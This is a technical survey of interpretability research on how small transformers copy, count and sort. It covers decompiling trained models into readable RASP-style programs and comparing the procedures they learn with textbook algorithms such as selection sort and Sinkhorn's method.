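Large language models train on far more varied data than list models, so they might learn to copy repeats in some other way. Veitsman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, even with repeats. They then gave the models paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random Latin-like filler text, where meaning is no help. The models made occasional mistakes, almost all of which began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, so matching that token alone was not enough to determine the next one.

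After further training on each task, their GPT-2 model made no mistakes on longer inputs for any task with a C-RASP program, but made some on every task without one. Larger pretrained models without this extra training did badly at retrieving the token after the first occurrence of a query, even though that task has a C-RASP program. Pretraining had therefore improved some abilities much more than others, without removing the limit on copying. These results are from 2025, but the models that Wen and colleagues tested in June 2026 still made mistakes on repetitive strings.

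### Markers that make repeats distinct

Copying a list with repeats is easier if every item has its own marker in front of it. The list a a b might become 7 a 8 a 9 b. After writing 8, the model finds the 8 in the source and copies the item after it. After writing an item, it writes the next marker in order. This works because no marker occurs twice in the source, even though items do. Li and McClelland's labels serve the same purpose in their reversing task.

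*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such markers. It uses a version of C-RASP with an unlimited supply of tokens, which a program can compare with one another without a separate rule for each. The supply has to grow with the list, because a fixed set of markers would eventually repeat. In practice, a model can read only a limited number of tokens, and half that many markers are enough. Training examples start from a random marker for the same reason that they start from a random position.

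Kraus and colleagues trained models to write out intermediate steps for tasks harder than plain copying, such as tracking five objects through a series of swaps. They didn't test plain copying itself. Models with markers stayed accurate up to about 1.7 times the training length, while models without them did much worse. These figures come from the three best seeds, which the researchers chose partly for their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do less well.

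## Counting upward and other procedures written out as short programs

A short program for a task shows how a transformer could solve it, but a trained model may do something else. Huang and colleagues instead start with a trained model, rewrite its weights as a program, and shorten the program until a person can read it. Programmers call this decompiling.

### Rewriting the weights

Huang and colleagues write their programs in D-RASP, a relative of the RASP languages in the previous section. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself. It can then use four operations:

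- `select` uses a table to compute an attention score for each pair of positions.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with softmax and averages a variable with them.
- `element_wise_op` transforms the variables at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` uses a table to turn a variable into logits.

The translation works because the vector at each position is a sum. In a model with one layer and one head, the head's input is the token's embedding plus a position vector. The attention score therefore splits into four parts (token with token, token with position, and so on), and each part becomes a `select` line. Two `aggregate` lines average the tokens and the positions separately. One line represents the MLP, five lines turn the resulting five variables into logits, and a last line adds the logits and applies softmax, for a total of 13 lines.

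Deeper models need far longer programs, because each layer needs a `select` line for every pair of variables from the layers before it. With four heads per layer, the number of variables can grow tenfold at each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The fourth layer alone needs $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, `select` lines. The whole four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads.

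### The normalization assumption

Layer normalization makes this translation difficult. Before using a vector, GPT-2-style models subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so (2, −2) and (4, −4) both become (1, −1). When the vector is a sum, the effect of each part therefore depends on the others, and separate lines of a program can't represent the parts.

Huang and colleagues assume that replacing the standard deviation at each normalization step with a number fixed for that step does not noticeably change the model's output. If that number is 2, the two vectors become (1, −1) and (2, −2), and the parts no longer interfere with one another. The translation is exact only if the replacement does not change the output at all.

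Huang and colleagues base the assumption on *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), in which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues made the same replacement in GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On one set of test texts, the loss was only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. However, Baroni and colleagues replaced one normalization step at a time and retrained the model after each, because replacing all the steps at once ruined the model. Their result therefore shows only that a model can learn, with retraining, to do without normalization. Huang and colleagues don't retrain their models, so they have to check the assumption for each one.

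### Cutting the program down

To shorten a program, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection in the model. Closing a gate replaces what passes through it with a constant, which carries no information about the input. They train the gates to keep as few connections as possible while changing the model's output as little as possible. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first remove whole connections between heads and MLPs, then individual paths through several layers, and finally individual parts of the attention scores.

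The last step is to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token", "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". If no operation fits, the learned table stays in the program and a person has to interpret its heatmap. In the published programs, simple operations replaced only 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the MLPs.

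A program counts as a success if its match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every step of the answer. This threshold is strict for long answers, because a program that disagreed with the model on a random 0.2% of individual numbers would match only about 90% of answers with 50 numbers. But the test inputs are random, so a program can pass without matching the model on rare lists, such as those with very large gaps.

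The biggest reduction came in a task that asks for the most frequent letter in a string. The models with 56 and 16,201,616 lines both came down to the same three:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

With no `select` line, attention is equal across all positions, so `a1` holds each token's share of the sequence. For the string o b r o, between a start token and SEP, the share is 1/3 for o and 1/6 for every other token. The second line gives each letter a logit in proportion to its share and ignores the special tokens, so the program outputs o.

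### Counting from 12 to 16

In the counting task, the input 12 16 SEP should lead to 12 13 14 15 16 and then an end token. Huang and colleagues extracted a ten-line program from a one-layer model with four heads. It uses two of the heads and has three sources of logits:

- A successor table maps the current token directly to the next number: 12 to 13, 13 to 14, and so on. It uses no attention.
- One head finds the starting number. At SEP, it attends to the smaller endpoint and raises that number's logit. At later steps, it attends to larger numbers, mainly the upper endpoint.
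- Another head also looks for larger numbers, and the MLP processes what it finds. When there is no larger number in the sequence, this path raises the logit of the end token.

| Last token | Successor table | Attention finds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | no clear successor | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| 13 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 17 | no larger number | end |

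The table and the heads can raise the logits of different numbers, so the output depends on their relative strength. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the successor table adds 10 to a logit and the first head adds 4. After 14, the table gives 15 a logit of 10 and the head gives 16 a logit of 4, so the model writes 15. At SEP, the table has no successor, so the head's 4 is enough to start the count with 12. After 16, the table still adds 10 to 17, so the end token needs a logit above 10 to stop the count.

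Zhou and colleagues had guessed a slightly different procedure, in which the model stops when the current number equals the second endpoint and otherwise adds one. The two stopping rules always agree on correct sequences but would differ after a mistake. If a model counting to 16 wrote 18 by mistake, it would continue to 19 under the guessed rule but stop under the extracted one, because 18 would be the largest number in the sequence. The extracted rule could not have worked in Zhou and colleagues' training, where each sequence also contained other counting problems, often with larger numbers, so their models must have learned to stop in some other way.

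The extracted program is also an unusual result of training. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with this architecture from different seeds. Only one was more than 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and only one yielded a program. Another model of the same shape, trained with a learning rate ten times as high, got every input of up to 50 tokens right but none of the longest ones. The successor table is unlikely to be the cause, since it does the same thing at every length. The more likely cause is an error in stopping, as in Zhou and colleagues' models.

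A second program came from a two-layer model. It also counts with successor tables, but it uses the second layer to decide when to stop, which makes that step harder to follow. When Huang and colleagues simplified the remaining operations, the program's match accuracy fell from 94% to 86%, so the readable version is below their threshold.

### A successor table is not addition

Adding one is a single rule that applies to every whole number, whereas a successor table stores a separate fact for each number in the vocabulary. The row that maps 36 to 37 does not determine what the row for 37 contains. These models have tokens for 150 numbers, so the table has no rows for any others. Giving the model a token for a new number would create a row that training had never adjusted.

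A model that counts correctly over longer ranges than it saw in training may still have memorised each number's successor separately. The training counts are short, but their endpoints are random, so together they include every step needed to count from 0 to 120. A better test would leave one step, such as 36 to 37, out of all the training data. A model that stores each successor separately would have no basis for getting that step right.

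Bagiński and Kolly's zero-layer sorting models also used the direct path to predict the next whole number. In the counting task, the same prediction is correct at every step except the first and last.

Language models seem to count using something closer to a general rule than a table of unrelated entries. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that increment numbers, months and days, turning Monday into Tuesday, for example. These heads rely on "mod 10" features, which represent a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10). Because 3, 13 and 23 share such a feature, what a model learns about going from 3 to 4 can also help it go from 13 to 14 and from 23 to 24. The shared feature doesn't by itself explain how a model gets from 19 to 20.

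### The sorting program

The program for sorting different numbers comes from a model with one layer, one head and an MLP:

```
s1         = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

`(a)` is a learned table that no simple operation could replace. Its entries are largest for numbers just above the current one and shrink for numbers further above it. At SEP, the head attends to the smallest number. The `aggregate` line blends the numbers the head attends to, and the MLP sharpens this blend into a single number.

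Suppose the model is given the list 10 15 4 9 and has just written 9. If the scores fall by 0.5 for each unit of distance and the filter is perfect, 10 has a weight of 92% in the blend and 15 has a weight of 8%. The MLP turns this blend into an output that clearly favors 10.

After the model writes 15, no larger number is left. The table's entries for numbers at or below the current one are very similar, so attention spreads over the whole sequence. If it were spread evenly, each of the four numbers would get 20%, since each occurs twice, and the start token and SEP would get 10% each. When the MLP receives such an even mix, it raises the logit of the end token.

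This confirms the main finding of the earlier hand analyses, that the head filters out everything up to the current number and ranks the rest by distance. The new evidence is stronger in one respect, because heatmaps alone can't show that nothing else matters. Huang and colleagues removed everything else, including all use of positions, and the remaining program still behaved like the model on most lists.

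The program stops when its search fails after the largest number, whereas in Urdshals and Urdshals' models the prediction at that point has no purpose. The program also uses the MLP to choose from the blend, as Gatmiry and colleagues suggested for their larger models.

After pruning, the program sorted 95% of test lists correctly and matched the model on 95%. Simplifying the learned table reduced both figures to 90%. The model itself sorted every test list of more than 50 tokens correctly, but only 97.8% of the shorter ones. Large gaps between values could explain the errors on shorter lists, since they are hard for next-larger lookup and most common in short lists. Huang and colleagues don't report which lists the model or the program got wrong.

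Sorting models varied much less between seeds than counting models did. All ten could sort the longest lists, and each yielded a program. Pruning left the same connections in all ten, and the correlation between their corresponding tables averaged 0.96.

A model can also change its program without getting better at its task. Huang and colleagues trained a model to copy lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. After 3,300 training steps, it matched pairs by adding two attention scores, one for each token. Later in training, its MLP instead combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and an attention head matched those combinations. The later program was more complicated but about as accurate.

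### Which models yielded programs

Besides the list tasks, Huang and colleagues trained models on the 17 formal languages mentioned in the previous section. A task counts as extending to longer inputs if at least one model was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens:

| | Extended to longer inputs | Did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| List and string tasks | 8 tasks, all yielded programs | 3 tasks, none did |
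| Formal languages | 14 languages, 9 yielded programs | 3 languages, none did |

The eight tasks include counting, sorting, and copying and reversing lists without repeated tokens. The three tasks where models neither worked on longer inputs nor could be decompiled are copying with repeats, binary addition and parity. Even among models trained on the same task, those that failed on longer inputs were generally hard to decompile too.

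Part of this pattern follows from the test. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, but the model was trained on inputs of at most 50. If the lengths are evenly spread, about two thirds of the test inputs are longer than any in training. If a model behaves erratically on those longer inputs, it is hard to find a short program that matches it, even if one does on shorter inputs.

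To test whether decompiling failed because models behaved erratically on long inputs, Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the models then passed the first stage of decompiling. For the other three, fixing the normalization still reduced match accuracy to nearly zero. Erratic behavior on long inputs therefore explained some of the failures, but other models were hard to decompile even where they gave the right answers.

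### Whether a failure means there is no program

Huang and colleagues interpret most failures as evidence that the model doesn't follow a short program. They acknowledge that the method could miss such a program, for example if the model needs real normalization or if its MLPs can't be split into simpler parts. To see how much normalization mattered, they pruned the failed models with it left in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%. This supports their interpretation, although pruning searches by gradual adjustment, so it may not find the smallest set of connections.

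The formal languages don't follow any simple rule. One group of them consists of strings of nested brackets with a limit on nesting depth. The method produced programs for limits of 2, 4 and 12, but not for a limit of 3. The program for a limit of 4 counts opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, and allows the string to end if none are. Changing the four to a three would give a short program for a limit of 3, and the model for that language was perfect at every length tested. Either this model solves the task in another way that depends on normalization, or the method failed to find the program.

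Another case is easier to reconcile with the theory. In one language, the model has to remember whether the most recent symbol other than 2 was a 0. C-RASP can't express this, yet the model got every random test string right. Huang and colleagues note that they didn't build difficult test strings for this language, which have exposed errors in other transformers. The lack of a C-RASP program may therefore be a better guide to what the model can do than its perfect score.

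When decompiling succeeds, it may be possible to prove properties of the program that can't be proved for the model directly. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for checking properties of C-RASP programs. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP computes the same functions as C-RASP when its programs round their results, don't use positions and restrict the numbers in their tables. A proof about such a program would cover every input, but it would apply to the trained model only on inputs where the program and model agree, and the 90% threshold allows them to differ on up to one input in ten.

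## How the learned procedures compare with textbook algorithms

Selection sort is one of the simplest textbook algorithms. It finds the smallest number in the list, moves it to the output, and repeats with the numbers that are left until there are none. It has four properties that a sorting algorithm should have:

- It sorts every valid input correctly.
- It compares any two numbers by the same rule, whatever their values.
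- It works on lists of any length.
- It stops when the list is sorted.

A short argument proves that selection sort is correct on every list. After $k$ steps the output contains the $k$ smallest numbers in order, and the next step adds the next smallest, so the same is true after $k+1$ steps. The same argument proves that next-larger lookup is correct if all the numbers are different, but a trained model may not follow that rule on every list.

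### Correctness, length and stopping

Few of the trained models are known to be correct on every input. Gross and colleagues' maximum-finding models average 99.92% accuracy over all possible lists. Lee and colleagues tested five sorting programs exhaustively, and only one made no mistakes. Qi and Zhong's model for distinct numbers sorted all 3,003 possible sets, though not in every input order.

Some models do well on lists longer than those they were trained on. The two-stage models of Gatmiry and colleagues, for example, were trained on lists of 16 numbers and still did well on lists of 256, the longest possible without repeats. If numbers can repeat, lists can grow without limit, and softmax eventually spreads attention too thinly. A textbook program also eventually runs out of memory, but that limit comes from the computer, not the method.

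Whether a model learns when to stop depends on how the researchers set up the task. Urdshals and Urdshals' models don't learn to stop, whereas Huang and colleagues' sorting model writes an end token when it finds no larger number. Qi and Zhong's bidirectional model doesn't need to learn when to stop, because it gives one output for each position in the list.

### The nearest textbook relatives

Next-larger lookup resembles selection sort but keeps no record of which numbers it has already used. Selection sort keeps that record by removing each number from the list after using it. The lookup relies instead on the last number written, since every number up to that one must already be in the output. This fails when numbers repeat. Yan and colleagues' mask, which hides each number after the model writes it, adds the missing record and makes the procedure a true selection sort.

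A textbook copying program tracks its position with a counter that goes up by one at each step. A transformer that copies or reverses by matching instead searches the input for the last token or tokens it wrote, so it can continue from the wrong position when they occur more than once.

Qi and Zhong's procedure for finding the $k$-th smallest number resembles a different textbook algorithm, quickselect. Quickselect picks a number from the list, counts how many others are smaller, discards the part of the list that can't contain the answer, and repeats this on the rest. The learned procedure also compares $k$ with a count of smaller numbers, but does so for all ten possible answers at once. Neither method has to find the $(k-1)$-th number first.

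### How much work the lookup takes

To write its first number, a next-larger lookup computes a score for each of the $n$ numbers in the list and for SEP. Every later output adds one more token to score, so the total for a one-head model is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (n+1+k) = \frac{3n^2+n}{2}.$$

The table compares this with the number of comparisons in selection sort and in merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results:

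| Numbers in the list | Scores, next-larger lookup | Comparisons, selection sort | Comparisons, merge sort (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 155 | 45 | 25 |
| 100 | 15,050 | 4,950 | 573 |
| 1,000 | 1,500,500 | 499,500 | 8,977 |

The work required by the lookup and by selection sort grows with the square of the list's length, while the work required by merge sort grows only slightly faster than the length. Computing an attention score also takes more work than making a comparison. In the baseline model of Urdshals and Urdshals, each score takes 48 multiplications.

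Attention has the advantage that it can compute all the scores for one output at the same time. With enough processors, the lookup takes $n$ sequential steps, one for each output, and the bidirectional model takes only one. Neither learns to reuse earlier comparisons, as merge sort does. The lookup scans the entire list again for every output, including the numbers it has already written.

### One comparison rule or a table of pairs

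A textbook sort compares 3 with 5 in the same way as 43 with 45. A transformer's QK circuit has a separate entry for each pair of tokens. The input doesn't encode that 43 and 45 are close together, since each is a token with its own row in the embedding matrix, so any consistency across pairs has to come from training.

Urdshals and Urdshals tried to measure this consistency, which they call translational symmetry, in *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*. The more consistent a table is, the clearer its stripes parallel to the diagonal. For each entry $W_{i,j}$ away from the edges of a table, they compute

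$$\left|W_{i,j} - \frac{W_{i-1,j+1}+W_{i+1,j-1}}{2}\right| - \left|W_{i,j} - \frac{W_{i-1,j-1}+W_{i+1,j+1}}{2}\right| .$$

The first term is large when the entry differs from its neighbours across the diagonal, and the second when it differs from those along the diagonal. The result is then averaged over the table and scaled by the average entry, so clear stripes give a high value and a uniform table gives zero.

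For example, in the idealised QK table with a slope of 1 and a filter of −25, the entry for the next whole number is −1. Its neighbours across the diagonal are −3 and −25, which average −14, and its neighbours along the diagonal are both −1. The entry therefore contributes $13 - 0 = 13$.

The highest values that the two-head models reached during training were:

| Model | Translational symmetry |
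|---|---|
| Baseline | about 1.75 |
| Without normalization | about 1.25 |
| Without weight decay | about 0.8 |
| Without either | about 0.35 |

The least symmetrical model still sorted with 100% accuracy, so a model can sort well with a fairly irregular table. The model without normalization reached only about 90%.

However, adding a constant to a whole row of the QK table can change the symmetry value without changing the attention. In the example, subtracting 5 from every entry in the middle row reduces the entry's contribution from 13 to 3. A low value could therefore come from harmless differences between rows. Away from the diagonal, the steady slope of the idealised table also contributes nothing, because each entry equals the average of its neighbours. The measure therefore mainly detects sharp bands and can miss whether the scores keep falling over large gaps. As Urdshals and Urdshals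 point out, it also treats the QK and OV circuits as independent, although they work together.

Urdshals and Urdshals later measured the QK slope, which addresses large gaps more directly. In their baseline model, the scores fell with distance in all five regions next to the diagonal of the QK tables, as they should. The scores rose with distance in one region far from the diagonal, which never came up in the training data. If the model had a single comparison rule, that rule should have carried over to this region.

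The way the heads divide the numbers also looks more like a lookup table. *Mech interp challenge November* reports that one head in McDougall's model handles numbers from about 28 to 37 and the other handles most of the rest. A textbook sorting algorithm compares all numbers by the same rule.

The maximum-finding models are closer to having one rule. A single component accounts for nearly all of their QK table, and in effect it places the 64 numbers on one scale and attends to the highest. But the models learn each number's position on that scale separately, so a 65th number would have none.

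### Failures on inputs that were rare in training

McDougall's one-layer sorting model fails on large gaps, while Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage models fail on runs of consecutive numbers. These are opposite weaknesses, but in both cases the training data contained few or no examples of the difficult inputs:

| Task | Difficult inputs | How common in training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of four numbers from 0 to 63 | All four numbers from 0 to 6 | 1 list in 7,000 |
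| Sorting ten numbers from 0 to 50 | Large gaps | Under 1% of predictions |
| Sorting 32 numbers from 1 to 256, single-stage | All 32 numbers consecutive | 1 list in $10^{39}$ |

Gatmiry and colleagues could replace one of these weaknesses with the other by changing the length of the training lists, which is the best evidence that the training data causes them. All the models handled gaps of up to 15, which were reasonably common even in the longest training lists.

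Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain high loss. In Qi and Zhong's model for distinct numbers, a gap of 6 makes up only about 0.03% of the gaps in training, about a seventh of the share of the rarest high-loss region present in Urdshals and Urdshals' training data. Qi and Zhong's model still sorts all nine sets with such a gap. There are so few possible sets that each appeared about 1,700 times in training, which may have been enough for the model to learn to sort them.

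Their causal model for lists with repeats, by contrast, failed on a list of six 8s and four 9s, although such lists were not rare in training. About 0.7% of its training lists were drawn from just 8 and 9, and about a fifth of those had six 8s and four 9s. Across 9,000 batches of 1,024 lists, that comes to more than 12,000 examples. Counting copies with averaged attention leaves only a small margin for error, so some inputs can remain difficult even after many training examples.

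### Approximation or rule-following

The strongest evidence that models follow rules is that some are right on inputs very unlike their training data. Two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers sort 32 consecutive numbers perfectly, and they can't have memorized the answer. Huang and colleagues also reduced a trained sorting model to a five-line program that matched the model on 95% of test lists.

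On this view, a failure on large gaps between numbers resembles an overflow error. A program that adds whole numbers can follow the rules of addition and still give a wrong answer when the result is too large for the computer's number format. The idealised QK table also applies the same rule to every pair of numbers and fails abruptly beyond a certain gap, so an abrupt failure is compatible with a single rule that works over a limited range.

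The strongest argument that the models learn approximations is that their limits depend on the training data. Models with the same architecture can handle different gaps after training on different lists, as one would expect from a curve fitted closely where data is plentiful and loosely elsewhere. A program's overflow limit, by contrast, depends on the number format, not on which sums the programmer tried while writing it. The attention scores also slope the wrong way in the region with no training examples, which supports this view.

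A single rule with a limited range should fail at about the same gap wherever that gap occurs, except near the ends of the number range. A table fitted pair by pair could handle a jump from 5 to 35 but fail on a jump from 15 to 45. For the one-layer model of Urdshals and Urdshals, the evidence favours the fitted table, since the slope changes direction between regions. For two-stage models, the question is open because Gatmiry and colleagues report results by the size of the gap, not by where it starts. These models' success on consecutive numbers makes a rule more plausible for small gaps than for large ones.

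### Sorting as a matching problem

*In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, 2026) proves that a transformer can approximately sort lists of any length, using a method quite unlike next-larger lookup. The method treats sorting as a matching problem. Each number $x_i$ goes to a different slot, and the slots have increasing values $y_1 < y_2 < \dots < y_n$. The matching that minimizes the sum of $(x_i - y_j)^2$ over all matched pairs puts the list in sorted order.

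For example, suppose the numbers are 7 and 3 and the slots are 1 and 2. Putting 3 first gives a total squared difference of $(3-1)^2 + (7-2)^2 = 29$, while putting 7 first gives $(7-1)^2 + (3-2)^2 = 37$. In general, if $a < b$ and $c < d$, matching $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$ gives a total that is $2(b-a)(d-c)$ smaller than the reverse matching. So whenever a matching puts a larger number before a smaller one, swapping the two reduces the total.

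To make the problem suitable for attention, the proof allows each number to be divided among several slots. The best division then has the form

$$P_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{-(x_i-y_j)^2 + u_i + v_j}{\lambda} - 1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much the matching is blurred. The adjustments $u_i$ and $v_j$ make sure that every number gives out the same total and every slot receives the same total. If too much goes to slot $j$, for instance, the method lowers $v_j$. In the construction that Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable optimal transport with transformers*, describes in detail, each layer has two attention heads. One updates all the $u_i$ and the other all the $v_j$, so each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a method that improves a solution by repeated small adjustments. The input includes extra columns where the model can store these values between layers.

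This construction has a single comparison rule by design, because the cost depends only on the difference between a number and a slot. It takes numbers as input instead of tokens, so it needs no table of pairs and can handle new values. It can also handle repeats, because equal numbers can fill neighbouring slots in either order.

The model sorts only approximately because it outputs weighted averages of the numbers, whereas a textbook sort rearranges them without changing them. With weights set by hand and attention read from layer 2,000, the model turned 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.0 into 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73. With the same weights, it sorted a list of eight numbers with a largest error of 0.035.

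According to Daneshmand, the error after $\ell$ layers is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\, e^{1/\lambda}}{\sqrt{\ell}} .$$

Doubling the list length requires twice as many layers to keep this bound the same, compared with eight times as many in the 2024 version of the proof. Halving the error requires four times as many layers. These errors are relative to the blurred matching, so accurate sorting also requires a small $\lambda$, which makes the bound much worse. The 2024 experiments used $\lambda = 0.005$, for which $e^{1/\lambda}$ is about $10^{87}$. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a network of realistic depth, even though the method worked in the examples.

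Sinkhorn's algorithm, a textbook method that alternately rescales the rows and columns of $P$, solves the same matching problem much faster. It needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ layers in the proof. Closing this gap is an open problem.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. In the 2024 experiments, a trained 20-layer model also gave good approximations on lists slightly longer than those in training. But those lists were shuffled versions of the slot values, so each number was already closest to its own slot. For the 2026 paper, Daneshmand trained a model on randomly generated sets of seven points, and the model still found approximate matchings for sets of nine. Going from seven to nine is a much weaker test of length generalization than going from 16 to 256.

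### Learning to swap neighbours

In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave transformers a task modelled on bubble sort, which sorts by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. They trained 475 small, one-head models on shuffled lists of the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8. At each step, a model chose two neighbouring numbers to swap and then received the new list. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of supplying the right answer at each step. A model gained 1 point when a swap completed the sort and lost 0.001 for any other swap.

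Among models with vectors of more than 16 entries, 99.2% of those trained on six numbers chose a correct swap for every possible order of the numbers, but only 37.4% of those trained on eight did.

In the accurate models, the attention scores at the last position tended to rise with the numbers, much as they do in the maximum-finding models. The model then usually swapped the pair with the largest difference between neighbouring scores. Given the list 2 1 6 3 5 4, bubble sort would first swap 2 and 1 because it works from left to right, while a model that followed the largest drop would first swap 6 and 3. Both methods need five swaps, because the list has five wrongly ordered pairs and each swap of two neighbours in the wrong order removes exactly one.

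The models follow this simple rule only partly. With large enough vectors, the attention scores put about 87% of pairs in the right order for lists of six and 78% for lists of eight, compared with 50% for random scores. The accurate models chose the swap with the largest difference about 76% of the time and one of the two largest more than 92% of the time. They can still be right on every list because several swaps are often correct, and a large drop in the scores is likely to reflect a real drop in the numbers even if the scores confuse a few close ones. Bhalla and colleagues did not alter the attention scores to see whether the chosen swaps changed, so the evidence for this mechanism is correlational.

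For lists of six, accuracy levelled off once the vectors had about six entries, but the ordering in the attention scores kept improving up to about 30 entries. Translational symmetry in the sorting models also kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving. Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how closely they follow a simple rule.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute some failures of the smaller models to a "local greedy trap", in which a model fixes an obvious local error when it should temporarily make the list less orderly. This explanation can't be right for a model that always swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, since every such swap brings the list one step closer to being sorted. The failing models must sometimes swap neighbours that were already in the right order.

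These models also have no way to stop. Bubble sort stops after a pass through the list with no swaps, but the models must output a swap at every step, even when the list is already sorted. The training program checks the order and ends the attempt when the list is sorted or after 1,000 swaps.
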